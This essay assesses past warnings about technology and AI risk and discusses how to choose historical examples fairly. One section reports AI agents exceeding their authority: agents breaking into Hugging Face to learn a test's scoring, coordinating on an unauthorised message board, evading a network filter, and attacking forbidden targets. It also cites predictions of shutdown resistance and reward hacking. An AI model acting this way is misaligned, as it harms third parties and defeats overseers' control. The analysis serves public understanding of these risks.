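The closest precedent for the fear of AI is the fear of molecular nanotechnology. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler described assemblers, machines too small to see that would build things atom by atom. They would need to work in vast numbers, because a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms and a single machine placing one atom a second would need more than a million billion years to assemble it. Drexler proposed that assemblers build more assemblers. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one would become 68 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours. They would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they did not run out of material long before then.

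Eric Drexler warned that self-replicating nanomachines might escape and consume the living world, an accident that became known as "grey goo". The warning spread in 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired that people should give up research on such machines.

Yudkowsky expected the danger from nanotechnology to come soon. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, quotes Yudkowsky's 1999 essay on the subject. Yudkowsky wrote that Drexler was then giving a rough date of 2013, but that his own guess was "no later than 2010". He thought deliberate misuse was virtually certain and feared it more than an accident. He also mentioned a graph of the smallest objects people could manipulate, which reached the scale of atoms only around 2035, but he set it aside because laboratories had recently begun to move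 single atoms.

Around 2005, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder had founded in 2002, also expected the technology within about ten years. It warned of an arms race and wanted a single international body to control development.

The forecast dates of 2010, 2013 and about 2015 all passed without anyone building an assembler. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, had argued in 2001 that the idea could not work. He wrote that a machine's atomic fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his design had no such fingers, and that enzymes already assemble molecules precisely. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, which limits what they can make. In 2006 the US National Research Council concluded in a review that nobody could yet reliably predict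 how fast or how accurately such machines might work.

A more practical obstacle was building the first assembler without already having one. Microscopes that move atoms one by one are slow, and the most famous demonstrations needed a vacuum and extreme cold. Government money for nanotechnology went mostly to new materials and ordinary chemistry.

No government banned the technology, so fear did not stop it and the warning cannot count as averted. The warning's dates were wrong, but whether it was false or only premature depends on whether assemblers are possible, which chemists and Drexler's supporters still dispute. The version in which replicators escape by accident has proved the weakest. Robert Freitas calculated in 2000 that replicators eating the biosphere slowly enough to warm the Earth by only 4°C would take about 20 months, and that faster ones would give off more heat and be easier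 to detect. In 2004 Phoenix and Drexler argued that a nanotechnology factory would not need free-roaming replicators at all. Drexler told Nature that year that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

The resemblance to AI is uncomfortable for pessimists. In both cases a small group of theorists predicted a runaway process within about 15 years and called for international control, and some people belonged to both groups. Yudkowsky still uses molecular machines in his accounts of how a superintelligence might kill everyone, while Drexler argued in 2019 that advanced AI need not take the form of agents with their own goals. But AI systems exist and have improved quickly, whereas nobody ever built even a primitive working assembler, and forecasters in 1999 were extrapolating from a few atoms on a metal surface.

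### Garfinkel's list

Garfinkel listed six examples to persuade people not to defer too much to Yudkowsky, the first of which was nanotechnology. He called the examples "cherry-picked" and said a full survey would surely give a better impression.

He regards two of the items as fairly clear failures. One is the nanotechnology forecast. The other is a 2001 forecast by Yudkowsky's institute that its own AI would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The institute's small team began designing a programming language for building that AI.

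The other items are more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement discovering the key to intelligence without much computing power. He thought it at least plausible that the economy could then grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. Garfinkel considers this very unlikely, given how much computing power and data recent progress has needed. He also accuses Yudkowsky of treating early arguments for AI risk as almost conclusive, relying too heavily on a theorem about rational choice, and never publicly taking account of his own mixed record.

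Defenders objected that Yudkowsky was about 20 when he made the clearest mistakes, and that on his website he disowns everything he wrote before 2002. One compared the nanotechnology essay to a silly school essay. The 2001 forecast also included the caveat that it was "only a guess" and depended on funding. On LessWrong, someone asked why Garfinkel had not made a list that was not cherry-picked. Another defender argued that original thinkers always have mixed records, because only people who make no bold claims can avoid getting them wrong.

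One commenter answered that disowning a prediction does not erase it. Garfinkel replied that few 20-year-olds help found an organisation because they expect a new technology to kill everyone within about ten years. But he admitted that he should have told readers how he chose his examples. He had read through old documents some years before and written down the examples that came to mind. He also thought that he had not properly defended his conclusion about deference.

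His list still shows that Yudkowsky has once before been confident, early and wrong about human extinction from a new technology. That is a good reason to judge Yudkowsky's arguments on their merits and to give his confidence little extra weight. The list cannot show how often he is wrong, because nobody knows how many predictions it leaves out. It is also not evidence about Hinton, Bengio or Russell, who did not make those forecasts.

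### GPT-2 and the 2024 elections

Warnings about AI go back at least 60 years. Fortune's *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024) describes an investigation by its reporter Gilbert Burck, who found scientists worrying about mass unemployment and even the end of civilisation. Burck expected computers to mass-produce popular tunes within about 20 years. Fortune judges that his timing was off by at least a factor of three, which makes his forecast premature rather than false.

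Critics often say that pessimists have since raised false alarms about particular AI systems. The person who checked the stories about trains asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe whose date had passed, and received none that qualified. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, many of them sympathetic to AI safety. People mostly sent proposals for regulation, which are not predictions. One was a 2023 report by The Future Society that proposed strict controls on models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations. Meta had already released a model above that threshold, and it did no great harm. If governments had adopted the proposal, a critic could have called it an unnecessary precaution.

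People most often cite GPT-2, a program that continues a passage of text. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version and warned that people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and phishing. Headline writers turned this into a claim that the model was too dangerous to release. OpenAI published larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's caution probably doesn't explain the lack of evidence, because two recent graduates of Brown University had published a model of the same size in August.

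This warning was wrong about GPT-2 and premature about programs of its kind. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that covert propaganda campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its later models, though none seemed to have gained much of an audience by doing so.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation, including AI-generated misinformation, as the most severe global risk of the next two years, when billions of people would be able to vote. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had already predicted that the 2024 elections would be "a mess" because social media companies were not protecting users from false AI-generated content.

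In July the writer Louis Anslow, who curates Pessimists Archive, called the result an awkward anti-climax. His assessment still held after the American vote. In the worst known American case, in January, a political consultant arranged phone calls to thousands of New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world. They found no intention to deceive in half of them, and thought people could have produced most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections.

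The strong prediction, that AI deception would throw the elections into chaos, was therefore false for 2024. A weaker prediction, that deepfakes would change a few thousand votes, is harder to judge because nobody can detect an effect that small. Few people on either side of the argument about extinction had based much of their case on what would happen in the elections, so the outcome is weak evidence about the reliability of AI risk pessimists in particular.

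### Agents that exceeded their authority

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro predicted that even a robot built only to play chess would be dangerous unless its designers took special precautions. He said it would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues made the more modest prediction that AI systems would find ways of scoring well that their designers had not intended.

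OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face was not supposed to be a target. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had made the attack public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation in August, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack's main purpose seemed to be to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

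That fits Amodei's prediction better than Omohundro's. The agents were trying to raise a score, and they used somebody else's computers to do it. Their original task also involved hacking, which makes the break-in less surprising than one by a chess robot. But Omohundro deserves some credit for predicting break-ins when most people would have thought the idea absurd.

The incident was one of several. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured how often such behaviour occurs. With its cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden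 targets without being asked in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model had done so in 6.3 per cent. These rates come from one artificial test, but they are better evidence than another anecdote.

The warning that AI agents would cross the limits people set for them has come true, but without the predicted catastrophe. OpenAI contained its agents and paused some of its training, and an optimist can cite this as trial and error working as LeCun described. A pessimist can answer that another agent got past its limits two months later.

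### Disputed verdicts

The "millennium bug" shows how hard it is to prove that a warning prevented a disaster. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion on repairs, and little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The danger was real, since programmers could reproduce the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. One failure in England gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. Sceptics note that Italy and Russia spent far less and also had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries used software that others had repaired, or depended less on computers. The worst predictions were probably false and the repairs probably prevented more ordinary failures, but nobody can say how much of the spending was necessary.

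| Warning | Most defensible verdict | What remains in dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Trains will drive passengers mad | False | Very little |
| Machines will take weavers' work | Fulfilled | Whether the benefits were worth it |
| Recombinant DNA will create deadly germs | Mostly false | Whether the ban on the riskiest experiments prevented harm |
| Computers will fail in 2000 | Partly averted | How much of the repair work was needed |
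| Nanotechnology will threaten humanity by about 2010 | False on the date | Whether assemblers are possible at all |
| People will misuse GPT-2 | Premature | How much effect later misuse has had |
| AI deception will disrupt the 2024 elections | False | Whether small effects went unnoticed |
| AI agents will exceed their authority | Fulfilled | Whether this makes catastrophe more likely |

"Premature" is the easiest of these verdicts to abuse, since a forecaster can apply it to any failed prediction by moving the date. Hinton said in 2023 that AI smarter than people would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so a critic may have to wait until 2043 to call him wrong. In early 2025, the AI safety supporter who examined the old scares proposed a stricter test, under which critics could fairly say the movement had raised a false alarm if no AI capable of disempowering humanity appeared within ten years at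 most.

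## Whether higher stakes excuse a one-sided list

A pessimist can admit that many old scares were false and still defend a list that contains only disasters, on the grounds that missing a real catastrophe does far more harm than responding to a false alarm. *How much should the ideal person cry wolf*, a post on LessWrong, illustrates this argument with numbers. If losing the flock is a hundred times worse than running out to meet a wolf that isn't there, it is worth accepting as many as 99 false alarms to stop one attack. By that standard, Mazur's 13 false alarms for 18 true ones would be a very good record.

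Pessimists have other reasons to dwell on disasters. An irreversible failure allows no second attempt, and nobody would be left to record an extinction. Engineers also study accidents more closely than uneventful days because accidents show how things fail.

### What the stakes change

The argument from unequal stakes is about decisions, and a simple rule makes it precise. Take a precaution if

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

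Here *p* is the probability of disaster without the precaution, *s* is the fraction of *p* that the precaution removes, *L* is the loss from a disaster, and *C* is the precaution's cost. Suppose the loss is 1,000, and the precaution costs 10 and halves the probability of disaster.

| Probability of disaster | Expected loss prevented | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 495 | Yes |
| 5% | 25 | Yes |
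| 2% | 10 | Breaks even |
| 1% | 5 | No |
| 0.001% | 0.005 | No |

If the loss were only 20, the same precaution would break even only if disaster were certain. Pessimists are therefore right that high stakes can justify acting against an improbable danger. But historical examples are evidence about *p*, and the rule already accounts for the stakes through *L*, so picking frightening examples because the loss would be enormous counts the loss twice.

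Counting the stakes twice can reverse the decision. Suppose a minister gives an AI catastrophe a 1 per cent chance, then hears about a hand-picked disaster and gives it the 4-to-1 weight that a randomly drawn one had in the earlier model. Her estimate rises to about 3.9 per cent. She takes the precaution at a cost of 10 because she expects it to prevent a loss of about 19. Under her original estimate, she would have expected it to prevent a loss of only 5 and would not have taken it. If she had started at 5 per cent, she would have taken it with or without the example.

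Estimates for AI cover the whole range of the table. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, with LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The 0.001 per cent in the last row comes from a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who called it just a guess at the upper limit on the chance that a single AI or person will dominate everyone else within ten years.

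When a precaution is cheap, high stakes excuse pessimists from proving that disaster is likely. Extinction would cost $8,000 trillion if we count only the eight billion people now alive and value each life at $1 million, far less than American regulators do. Halving the risk would then be worth $40 billion if the probability of extinction were 0.001 per cent, and $40 trillion, about a third of the world's annual output, if it were 1 per cent. A modest programme of safety research could justify its cost at either probability, but a long worldwide halt to AI development might do so only at the higher one. The people who want the strongest restrictions therefore have the greatest need for an unbiased estimate.

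A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that the shepherd and his neighbours may have different stakes. If an attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for him but only 10 times as bad for them, the twentieth false alarm may be worth it to him and not to them, so they ignore the twenty-first alarm. Pessimists who count the lives of future generations are in the shepherd's position when they address voters who care mostly about people alive today.

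### Unlimited losses and risky precautions

Some people regard extinction as an unlimited loss because it would also prevent every future generation from existing. The rule then stops being useful, since any probability above zero multiplied by an unlimited loss gives an unlimited result. A one-in-a-trillion danger would justify the same sacrifice as an even chance, so evidence about *p* would make no difference, whether or not it was selectively cited.

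Blaise Pascal argued in a similar way for belief in God, and critics objected that his reasoning would support any other religion that promised an infinite reward. The same problem arises with AI. A ban might prevent extinction, but so might an advanced AI that stopped a pandemic. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, banning AI and hurrying to build it both have infinite expected value, so comparing their expected values cannot show which is better. One solution is to give the loss a very large but finite value. Another is to ask which choice makes extinction from any cause less likely, which requires honest probability estimates for both.

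The cost of a precaution must also include the harm it may do. At a 5 per cent probability, the precaution in the table prevents an expected loss of 25. If it also has a 2 per cent chance of causing a separate loss of 1,000, that adds an expected loss of 20 to its cost of 10, and it is no longer worth taking. The 1976 swine flu programme, which gave some people a nerve disease and prevented no pandemic, is a small example. If careful AI developers halt, less careful ones might take the lead, and a pessimist who appeals to high stakes has to apply them to that danger too.

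Raising the estimated probability of a disaster may weaken people's motive to prevent it. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people as impatient partly because they may die and partly because everyone may. Having children can at least partly make up for the risk of one's own death, but nothing comparable makes up for extinction, so the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient. If that risk is 1 per cent a year, there is a 61 per cent chance that anyone will be alive to enjoy a benefit due in 50 years. At 5 per cent a year, the chance falls to 8 per cent, and people have less reason to make sacrifices for that benefit. This result comes from theory rather than from observing how frightened people behave. A precaution that reduced the danger quickly would still be worth more when the danger was high.

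### Only one attempt

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into the periods before and after AI becomes able to kill everyone. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but the ideas have to work on the first try in the second.

Being able to recover from failures greatly reduces the chance of ruin. Suppose a technology goes through ten stages, each with a 5 per cent chance of a serious failure. The chance of ruin is about 40 per cent if every failure is final, but about 5 per cent if people can recover from nine failures in ten.

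Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there is a sharp line between before and after. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Like LeCun, they argue that repeated correction makes technologies safe, and they give cars, planes and electricity as examples. They say an AI system can be somewhere between helpless and able to conquer the world, just as Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't wipe out humanity. They expect AI systems to pass through this middle range, where developers can still correct them, and they credit repeated correction with making language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

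Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the point about gradual progress with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. However slowly the dragons grow, they will roast their owners once they mature. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would help. A commenter offered a better comparison with early humans, who were more intelligent than other animals but not more powerful than all of them together, until one further step let *Homo sapiens* wreak havoc across the globe. A long period in which AI was similarly limited would not guarantee a clear warning before it ended.

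Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book makes no testable predictions about today's systems. They compare its suspicion of friendly chatbots to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office means to poison everyone. Another commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving one's trainers, may appear only once systems are capable of it. That is a fair reason to expect little evidence now, but it isn't evidence of danger and doesn't by itself justify a high probability of disaster.

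The break-in at Hugging Face, eight months after the essay appeared, supports each side in part. Barnett and colleagues had named "reward hacking", or finding unintended ways to score well, among the most plausible future risks, and OpenAI did recover, but the company was slow to suspect its own agents.

If AI does allow only one attempt, the relevant evidence is how other first attempts went, including those that worked. A list of disasters is the wrong evidence because it omits the successes and can include failures that came much later. Chernobyl's fourth reactor had run for more than two years when it exploded, and thalidomide had been on sale for four years before doctors identified the harm. The relevant cases include the first Ariane 5 rocket, which blew up about 40 seconds after lift-off in 1996, and the first space shuttle launched into orbit, which carried two astronauts in 1981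 and brought them home safely.

### Disasters that leave no observers

Optimists sometimes point out that no technology has wiped out humanity. Pessimists reply that if one had, nobody would be left to report it. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a toy model to show that survivors tend to underestimate the risk of catastrophe when they judge it from their own past.

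In an invented example of this effect, a catastrophe strikes half of 1,000 Earth-like planets. Intelligent life later appears on only one in ten of the planets struck, but on all the others. Observers then live on 550 planets. Only 50 of these, or 9 per cent, have a catastrophe in their past, although the true risk was 50 per cent.

In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom raised the same problem with the safety arguments for particle colliders. Earth's long survival does not prove that planet-destroying events are rare, because observers can only find that their own species has survived. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided the problem by using Earth's age. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that these events strike a planet less than once in a billion years. Their limit covers only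 events unrelated to human activity, so it does not apply to AI.

Survival may still be evidence of safety. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and survives because every shot misses. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen had missed on purpose. If the same reasoning applies here, humanity's survival to the year 2000 counts against Bertrand Russell's odds.

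The observer argument is a sound reply to anyone who treats survival as proof of safety, but it doesn't justify a one-sided list. Every disaster pessimists cite left many people alive to record it, and the same people could record the false alarms.

### Accidents and uneventful days

Engineers learn a lot from accidents. Chernobyl made it widely known that the reactor's shutdown rods could briefly speed up the reaction, which years of normal operation had not done. But engineers also need records of uneventful days to find out what causes an accident.

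On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, engineers and managers argued about whether cold weather would harm the rubber seals in its booster rockets. They looked at earlier launches on which the seals had been damaged, but left out the launches with no damage. The damage had occurred on both warm and cool days, so temperature didn't seem to matter much.

The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident included the launches without seal damage, which had been left out earlier. The seals had shown damage on all four launches at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F (19°C) or above. Challenger lifted off at close to freezing, and all seven people aboard died. Including the undamaged launches would have made the warning much stronger. Pessimists who leave out successes may likewise be discarding the evidence that best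 shows which conditions are dangerous.

### The charge that AI is exempt from history

*But AI is Different*, a 2026 essay on a Substack about AI policy, accuses pessimists of refusing to let history count against them. It gives these examples:

- People have controlled coerced populations for thousands of years, so they could control AI. Pessimists answer that slaves had human goals and limited power.
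- Humans and chimpanzees don't strictly optimise for anything, so AI may not either. Pessimists answer that a sufficiently intelligent system would find ways to do so.
- Shortages of computing power limit how fast AI can improve itself. Pessimists answer that a more capable system would get around limits that people think are fixed.

In each case, pessimists reject the comparison by imagining a system so powerful that the comparison no longer applies. The essay calls this "reference-class escape" and argues that no observation could refute a belief protected in this way. It says this habit is why people who know the same facts give probabilities as far apart as 0.01 and 0.5. It adds that scholars still disagree about what ended slavery, even with full archives, so nobody should trust an armchair argument about a machine that does not exist.

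A commenter that introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci replied that this uncertainty applies in both directions. If predictions about an unprecedented system are unreliable, so is the prediction that AI will behave like earlier technologies. Luci concluded that people should be very unsure, and that unequal stakes then favour caution. Luci is right about the uncertainty, and the argument from stakes works for precautions that require little sacrifice. But someone who is very unsure could put the probability of disaster at 1 per cent or at 20, and weighing the stakes can favour a more demanding precaution at 20 per cent but not at 1.

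Another commenter thought historical comparisons were useful for predicting how fast businesses will adopt AI but much less useful for predicting what AI will be able to do. Electricity, television and telephones did not automate all mental work, but nobody had a clear explanation of how they could have. That is a good reason to set a comparison aside, because it is based on the relevant difference and doesn't depend on how the earlier case ended.

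Critics could go further than the essay and charge that pessimists cite history when it helps and call AI unprecedented when it doesn't. To prove this, they would have to show the same person doing both. *AI is Not Normal Technology* comes close, since it rejects the comparison with ordinary technologies but uses the history of chess to suggest how well its opponents' argument may hold up over time. Yudkowsky and Soares are a clearer case. They use a nuclear reactor to explain how a narrow margin can lead to disaster, but deny that the gradual improvement of ordinary technologies is any guide to superintelligence.

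Pessimists who compare AI to a reactor but not to a car are not necessarily being inconsistent. AI could have a reactor's narrow safety margin and permit fewer mistakes than a car does. But each of those claims needs its own evidence from AI. A writer who calls AI wholly unprecedented cannot consistently cite Chernobyl either, since it would then be no more relevant to AI than the turbojet is.

Optimists do the same with benefits. Andreessen treats the fear of AI as one more moral panic, but he also calls AI quite possibly the most important thing civilisation has ever created. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, and judged this plausible but far from certain. They could point to the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, but they were still prepared to set aside more than a century of fairly steady growth. Someone who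 expects AI to bring faster growth than ever before can't rely on history alone to show that AI will be safe. LeCun is more consistent, since he denies that AI differs in kind from earlier technological revolutions and doubts that today's language models will lead to human-level intelligence.

### What false alarms do to credibility

People who raise a false alarm may lose some of their audience, even if raising it was justified. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this happens in workplaces. Designers set safety alarms to go off at the slightest irregularity because a missed emergency is worse than a false alarm. Most of the alarms are then false, and operators who lose trust in them respond more slowly or less often. The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that early action similarly declines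 for hazards with many false alarms.

The size of the effect is harder to establish outside the laboratory, because people who hear many false alarms also tend to live in more dangerous places. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, avoided this problem with an online experiment on 2,000 British residents. In each of ten rounds, participants had 500 points, worth £5, saw a forecast of the chance of extreme weather that would wipe out those points, and stated how much they would pay for protection. For nine rounds, some got accurate forecasts, some got too many warnings and some got too few. False alarms occurred in 48 per cent of rounds for the group with too many warnings and 13 per cent for the accurate group. In the tenth round, everyone got an accurate forecast.

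| Forecasts in the first nine rounds | Average offer after a warning | Average offer without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 330 points | 170 points |
| Too many warnings | 305 points | 170 points |
| Too few warnings | 349 points | 202 points |

False alarms reduced the response to a later warning by about 8 per cent. If the precaution in the decision rule lost the same share of its effectiveness, it would prevent an expected loss of 23 instead of 25 and still easily be worth its cost. The stated probability of extreme weather affected people's offers more than their experience of false alarms did.

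Other experiments also suggest that people who issue warnings should give a probability. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide whether to salt a town's roads on advice that was sometimes wrong. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and slightly reducing the rate made no significant difference. Adding a probability to the forecast improved both the decisions and people's willingness to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a game in which unqualified recommendations to take unusual action were less effective than probabilities, because their false certainty made them more vulnerable to false alarms.

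Lost trust does not always change what people are willing to do. In *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025) showed Germans ten real statements about COVID-19 by well-known scientists. For one group, eight of the statements had proved correct. For the other, only two had, though they came from the same scientists. Across three experiments with 3,761 people, the second group trusted scientists less but was no less willing to keep its distance, wear masks or get vaccinated. The incorrect statements were not all false alarms, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of false alarms.

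People who might raise an alarm already worry about their reputations. In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies, with 5,342 participants, in which people hesitated to warn of unlikely but very large dangers because they expected to be blamed if nothing happened. AI researchers shared this fear, which may also skew what the public hears. If people who put the danger at 2 per cent keep quiet and those who put it at 90 per cent speak up, the published warnings will suggest more confidence than the field has, even if every speaker is honest. Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously.

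A single false alarm should do little damage to a careful warner's credibility. *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* urges people not to dismiss a warner because an unlikely disaster failed to happen. If one forecaster gives a disaster a 5 per cent chance and another gives it 1 per cent, the absence of a disaster favours the second by only 1.04 to 1. After twenty separate warnings like this and no disaster, the ratio is about 2.3 to 1. The LessWrong post on crying wolf therefore asks people to collect and score a warner's whole record of predictions, which they can't do if the warner leaves out the false alarms.

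## A common standard for choosing examples, applied to both sides

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, proposed that anyone who argues about AI from a class of past cases should deliberately search for every relevant example, including those that suggest the wrong picture, and only then work out a base rate. He also thought people should rely much less on comparisons of any kind and argue from detailed claims about AI instead.

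### Chimpanzees and golden retrievers

Barnett took his main example from a podcast in which Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who studies AI risk, repeated a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Even if you treat the animal well and find it charming, it could tear your face off when it grows up. Barnett asked why she had chosen a chimpanzee when a golden retriever would have been equally valid. He accepted that the chimpanzee shows that a well-treated AI *could* turn on its makers, but he saw no reason to prefer it to the retriever as a guide to what an AI probably would do.

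The comments on his proposal raised several objections:

- One reader thought that most people need something concrete to hold on to, so giving up comparisons would mean losing the argument. This reader suggested pairing each comparison with a plausible rival and explaining where AI lies between the two.
- Another pointed out that the podcast's host had offered a rival, a designed tool such as Google Maps. Barnett replied that well-informed optimists don't think of AI that way, so the rival was too easy to dismiss.
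- Others doubted that anyone can do without comparisons. Barnett himself had written that AIs would be "born directly into our society", which made one reader think of children. He answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument.
- A physicist's textbook can compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, another reader noted, and nobody minds that the two are very different. What matters is whether the comparison supports the particular point.

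Pairing is an improvement, but the writer still picks the rival, as the exchange about Google Maps shows. Barnett's own rule works better here. Someone who listed all the animals that people raise would find dogs and horses on one side and chimpanzees and lions on the other, and would notice that people have bred the first group for thousands of years. Breeding can also work quickly. In an experiment that began in the Soviet Union in 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and his colleagues let only the tamest foxes reproduce, and within ten generations some of the foxes wagged their tails and sought human company.

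The useful question is therefore whether training an AI resembles breeding an animal or only rearing one, and we need both the chimpanzee and the retriever examples to raise it. Like breeders, developers discard versions that behave badly, but only when they notice the bad behaviour.

### Six rules

A workable standard needs to be a little more specific than Barnett's:

1. Say whether the example shows that something can happen, how it happens or how often it happens.
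2. Decide which cases count before looking at how they ended.
3. Look for the most similar case that ended differently.
4. Count contained failures and false alarms as well as disasters and triumphs.
5. Name the most important difference between the case and AI.
6. Accept the same inference when an opponent makes it.

The first rule is to state what an example is meant to show, because that determines how much work the other rules require. One true case is enough to show that something can happen, but a claim that it happens "often" requires a count.

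Political scientists have shown that choosing cases by their outcomes can mislead researchers. In a 1990 article, Barbara Geddes examined the belief that poor countries grow faster if their governments repress trade unions. Scholars had based this belief on fast-growing places such as South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, which did repress them. When Geddes looked at developing countries in general, the relationship largely disappeared, because many governments had repressed unions and seen little growth. Deciding in advance which countries to include would have prevented the mistake.

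But if writers had to include every comparable case, an optimist could add thousands of harmless kitchen gadgets to the list and claim a tiny rate of disaster. James Mahoney and Gary Goertz addressed this problem in 2004 with what they called the possibility principle. Researchers who study why an outcome occurs should compare the cases where it occurred with cases where it was possible but didn't occur, and ignore cases where it was impossible. Kitchen gadgets don't belong on the list because they could never have killed millions of people. The standard includes the most similar case and contained failures, such as a reactor that overheated behind a concrete wall, because disaster was possible in those cases.

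The last two rules come from research on how governments use history. Richard Neustadt, co-author of the report on the swine flu programme, wrote *Thinking in Time* (1986) with the historian Ernest May. They advised officials to list the similarities and differences between a past case and the present one before using the past case in an argument.

That helps only if officials examine the comparisons they like as well as the ones they dislike. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) describes how American leaders debated sending large forces to Vietnam in 1965. Many of them thought of Korea, where American troops had saved the South. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed the escalation, had written a list in 1964 of the differences between Korea and Vietnam, and he preferred the comparison with the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security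 adviser, wrote a careful memo on why the French case did not apply, in effect following the rule about differences but only against his opponent's comparison. The administration continued to rely on the comparison with Korea despite Ball's objections.

### Two texts from June 2023

Andreessen's *Why AI Will Save the World* and the Center for AI Safety's *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) appeared in the same month, so they make a fair pair to compare. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world'* (Guzman, 2023) describes Andreessen's essay as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. The Center's paper is several times longer and also addresses a wide audience. Its authors revised it later that year.

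The tables below include an item if it is a real event, technology, practice or forecast and the writer uses it to support a claim about AI or how people will handle it. They leave out fiction, animals, general remarks, the behaviour of AI systems and comparisons meant only to discredit opponents, such as Andreessen's references to Californian cults. Items that appear twice count once.

| Andreessen's examples | How they turned out, in his account | What he uses them for |
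|---|---|---|
| Electric lighting, cars, radio, the internet, an earlier alarm about AI | The feared catastrophe never came | How often alarms are wrong |
| Mechanical looms, outsourcing in the 2000s, automation in the 2010s | Mass unemployment never came | How often alarms are wrong |
| Computers, mobile phones, search engines, Tesla's cars, Marx's forecast about inequality | Benefits spread widely, so Marx was wrong | How new products reach everyone |
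| Microchips, 4,000 years of rising living standards | Great benefit | How much good AI could do |
| Fire, rocks, word processors, Photoshop | Useful but open to misuse | Why misuse does not justify a ban |
| Alcohol prohibition, bank reform after 2008, moderation of social media | Vested interests or censors gained | How restrictions go wrong |
| The Cold War | The West won | How to compete with China |

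Andreessen therefore gives 23 examples, although another reader might merge or split a few. Almost all the failures among them are attempts to restrict something. The most serious harm he attributes to a technology is fire burning down cities, which Jacobs marked in the margin as the first such harm in the essay.

His claim about "every new technology that matters" needs a rule for which technologies matter, because people judge that partly by whether a technology succeeded.

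Examples of failed restriction also need to be set beside the most similar cases in which restriction worked. These include Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide and the 1987 Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the CFCs that were destroying the ozone layer. The layer is now slowly recovering. Even the bank reforms did some good, because the extra capital they required helped banks through the pandemic.

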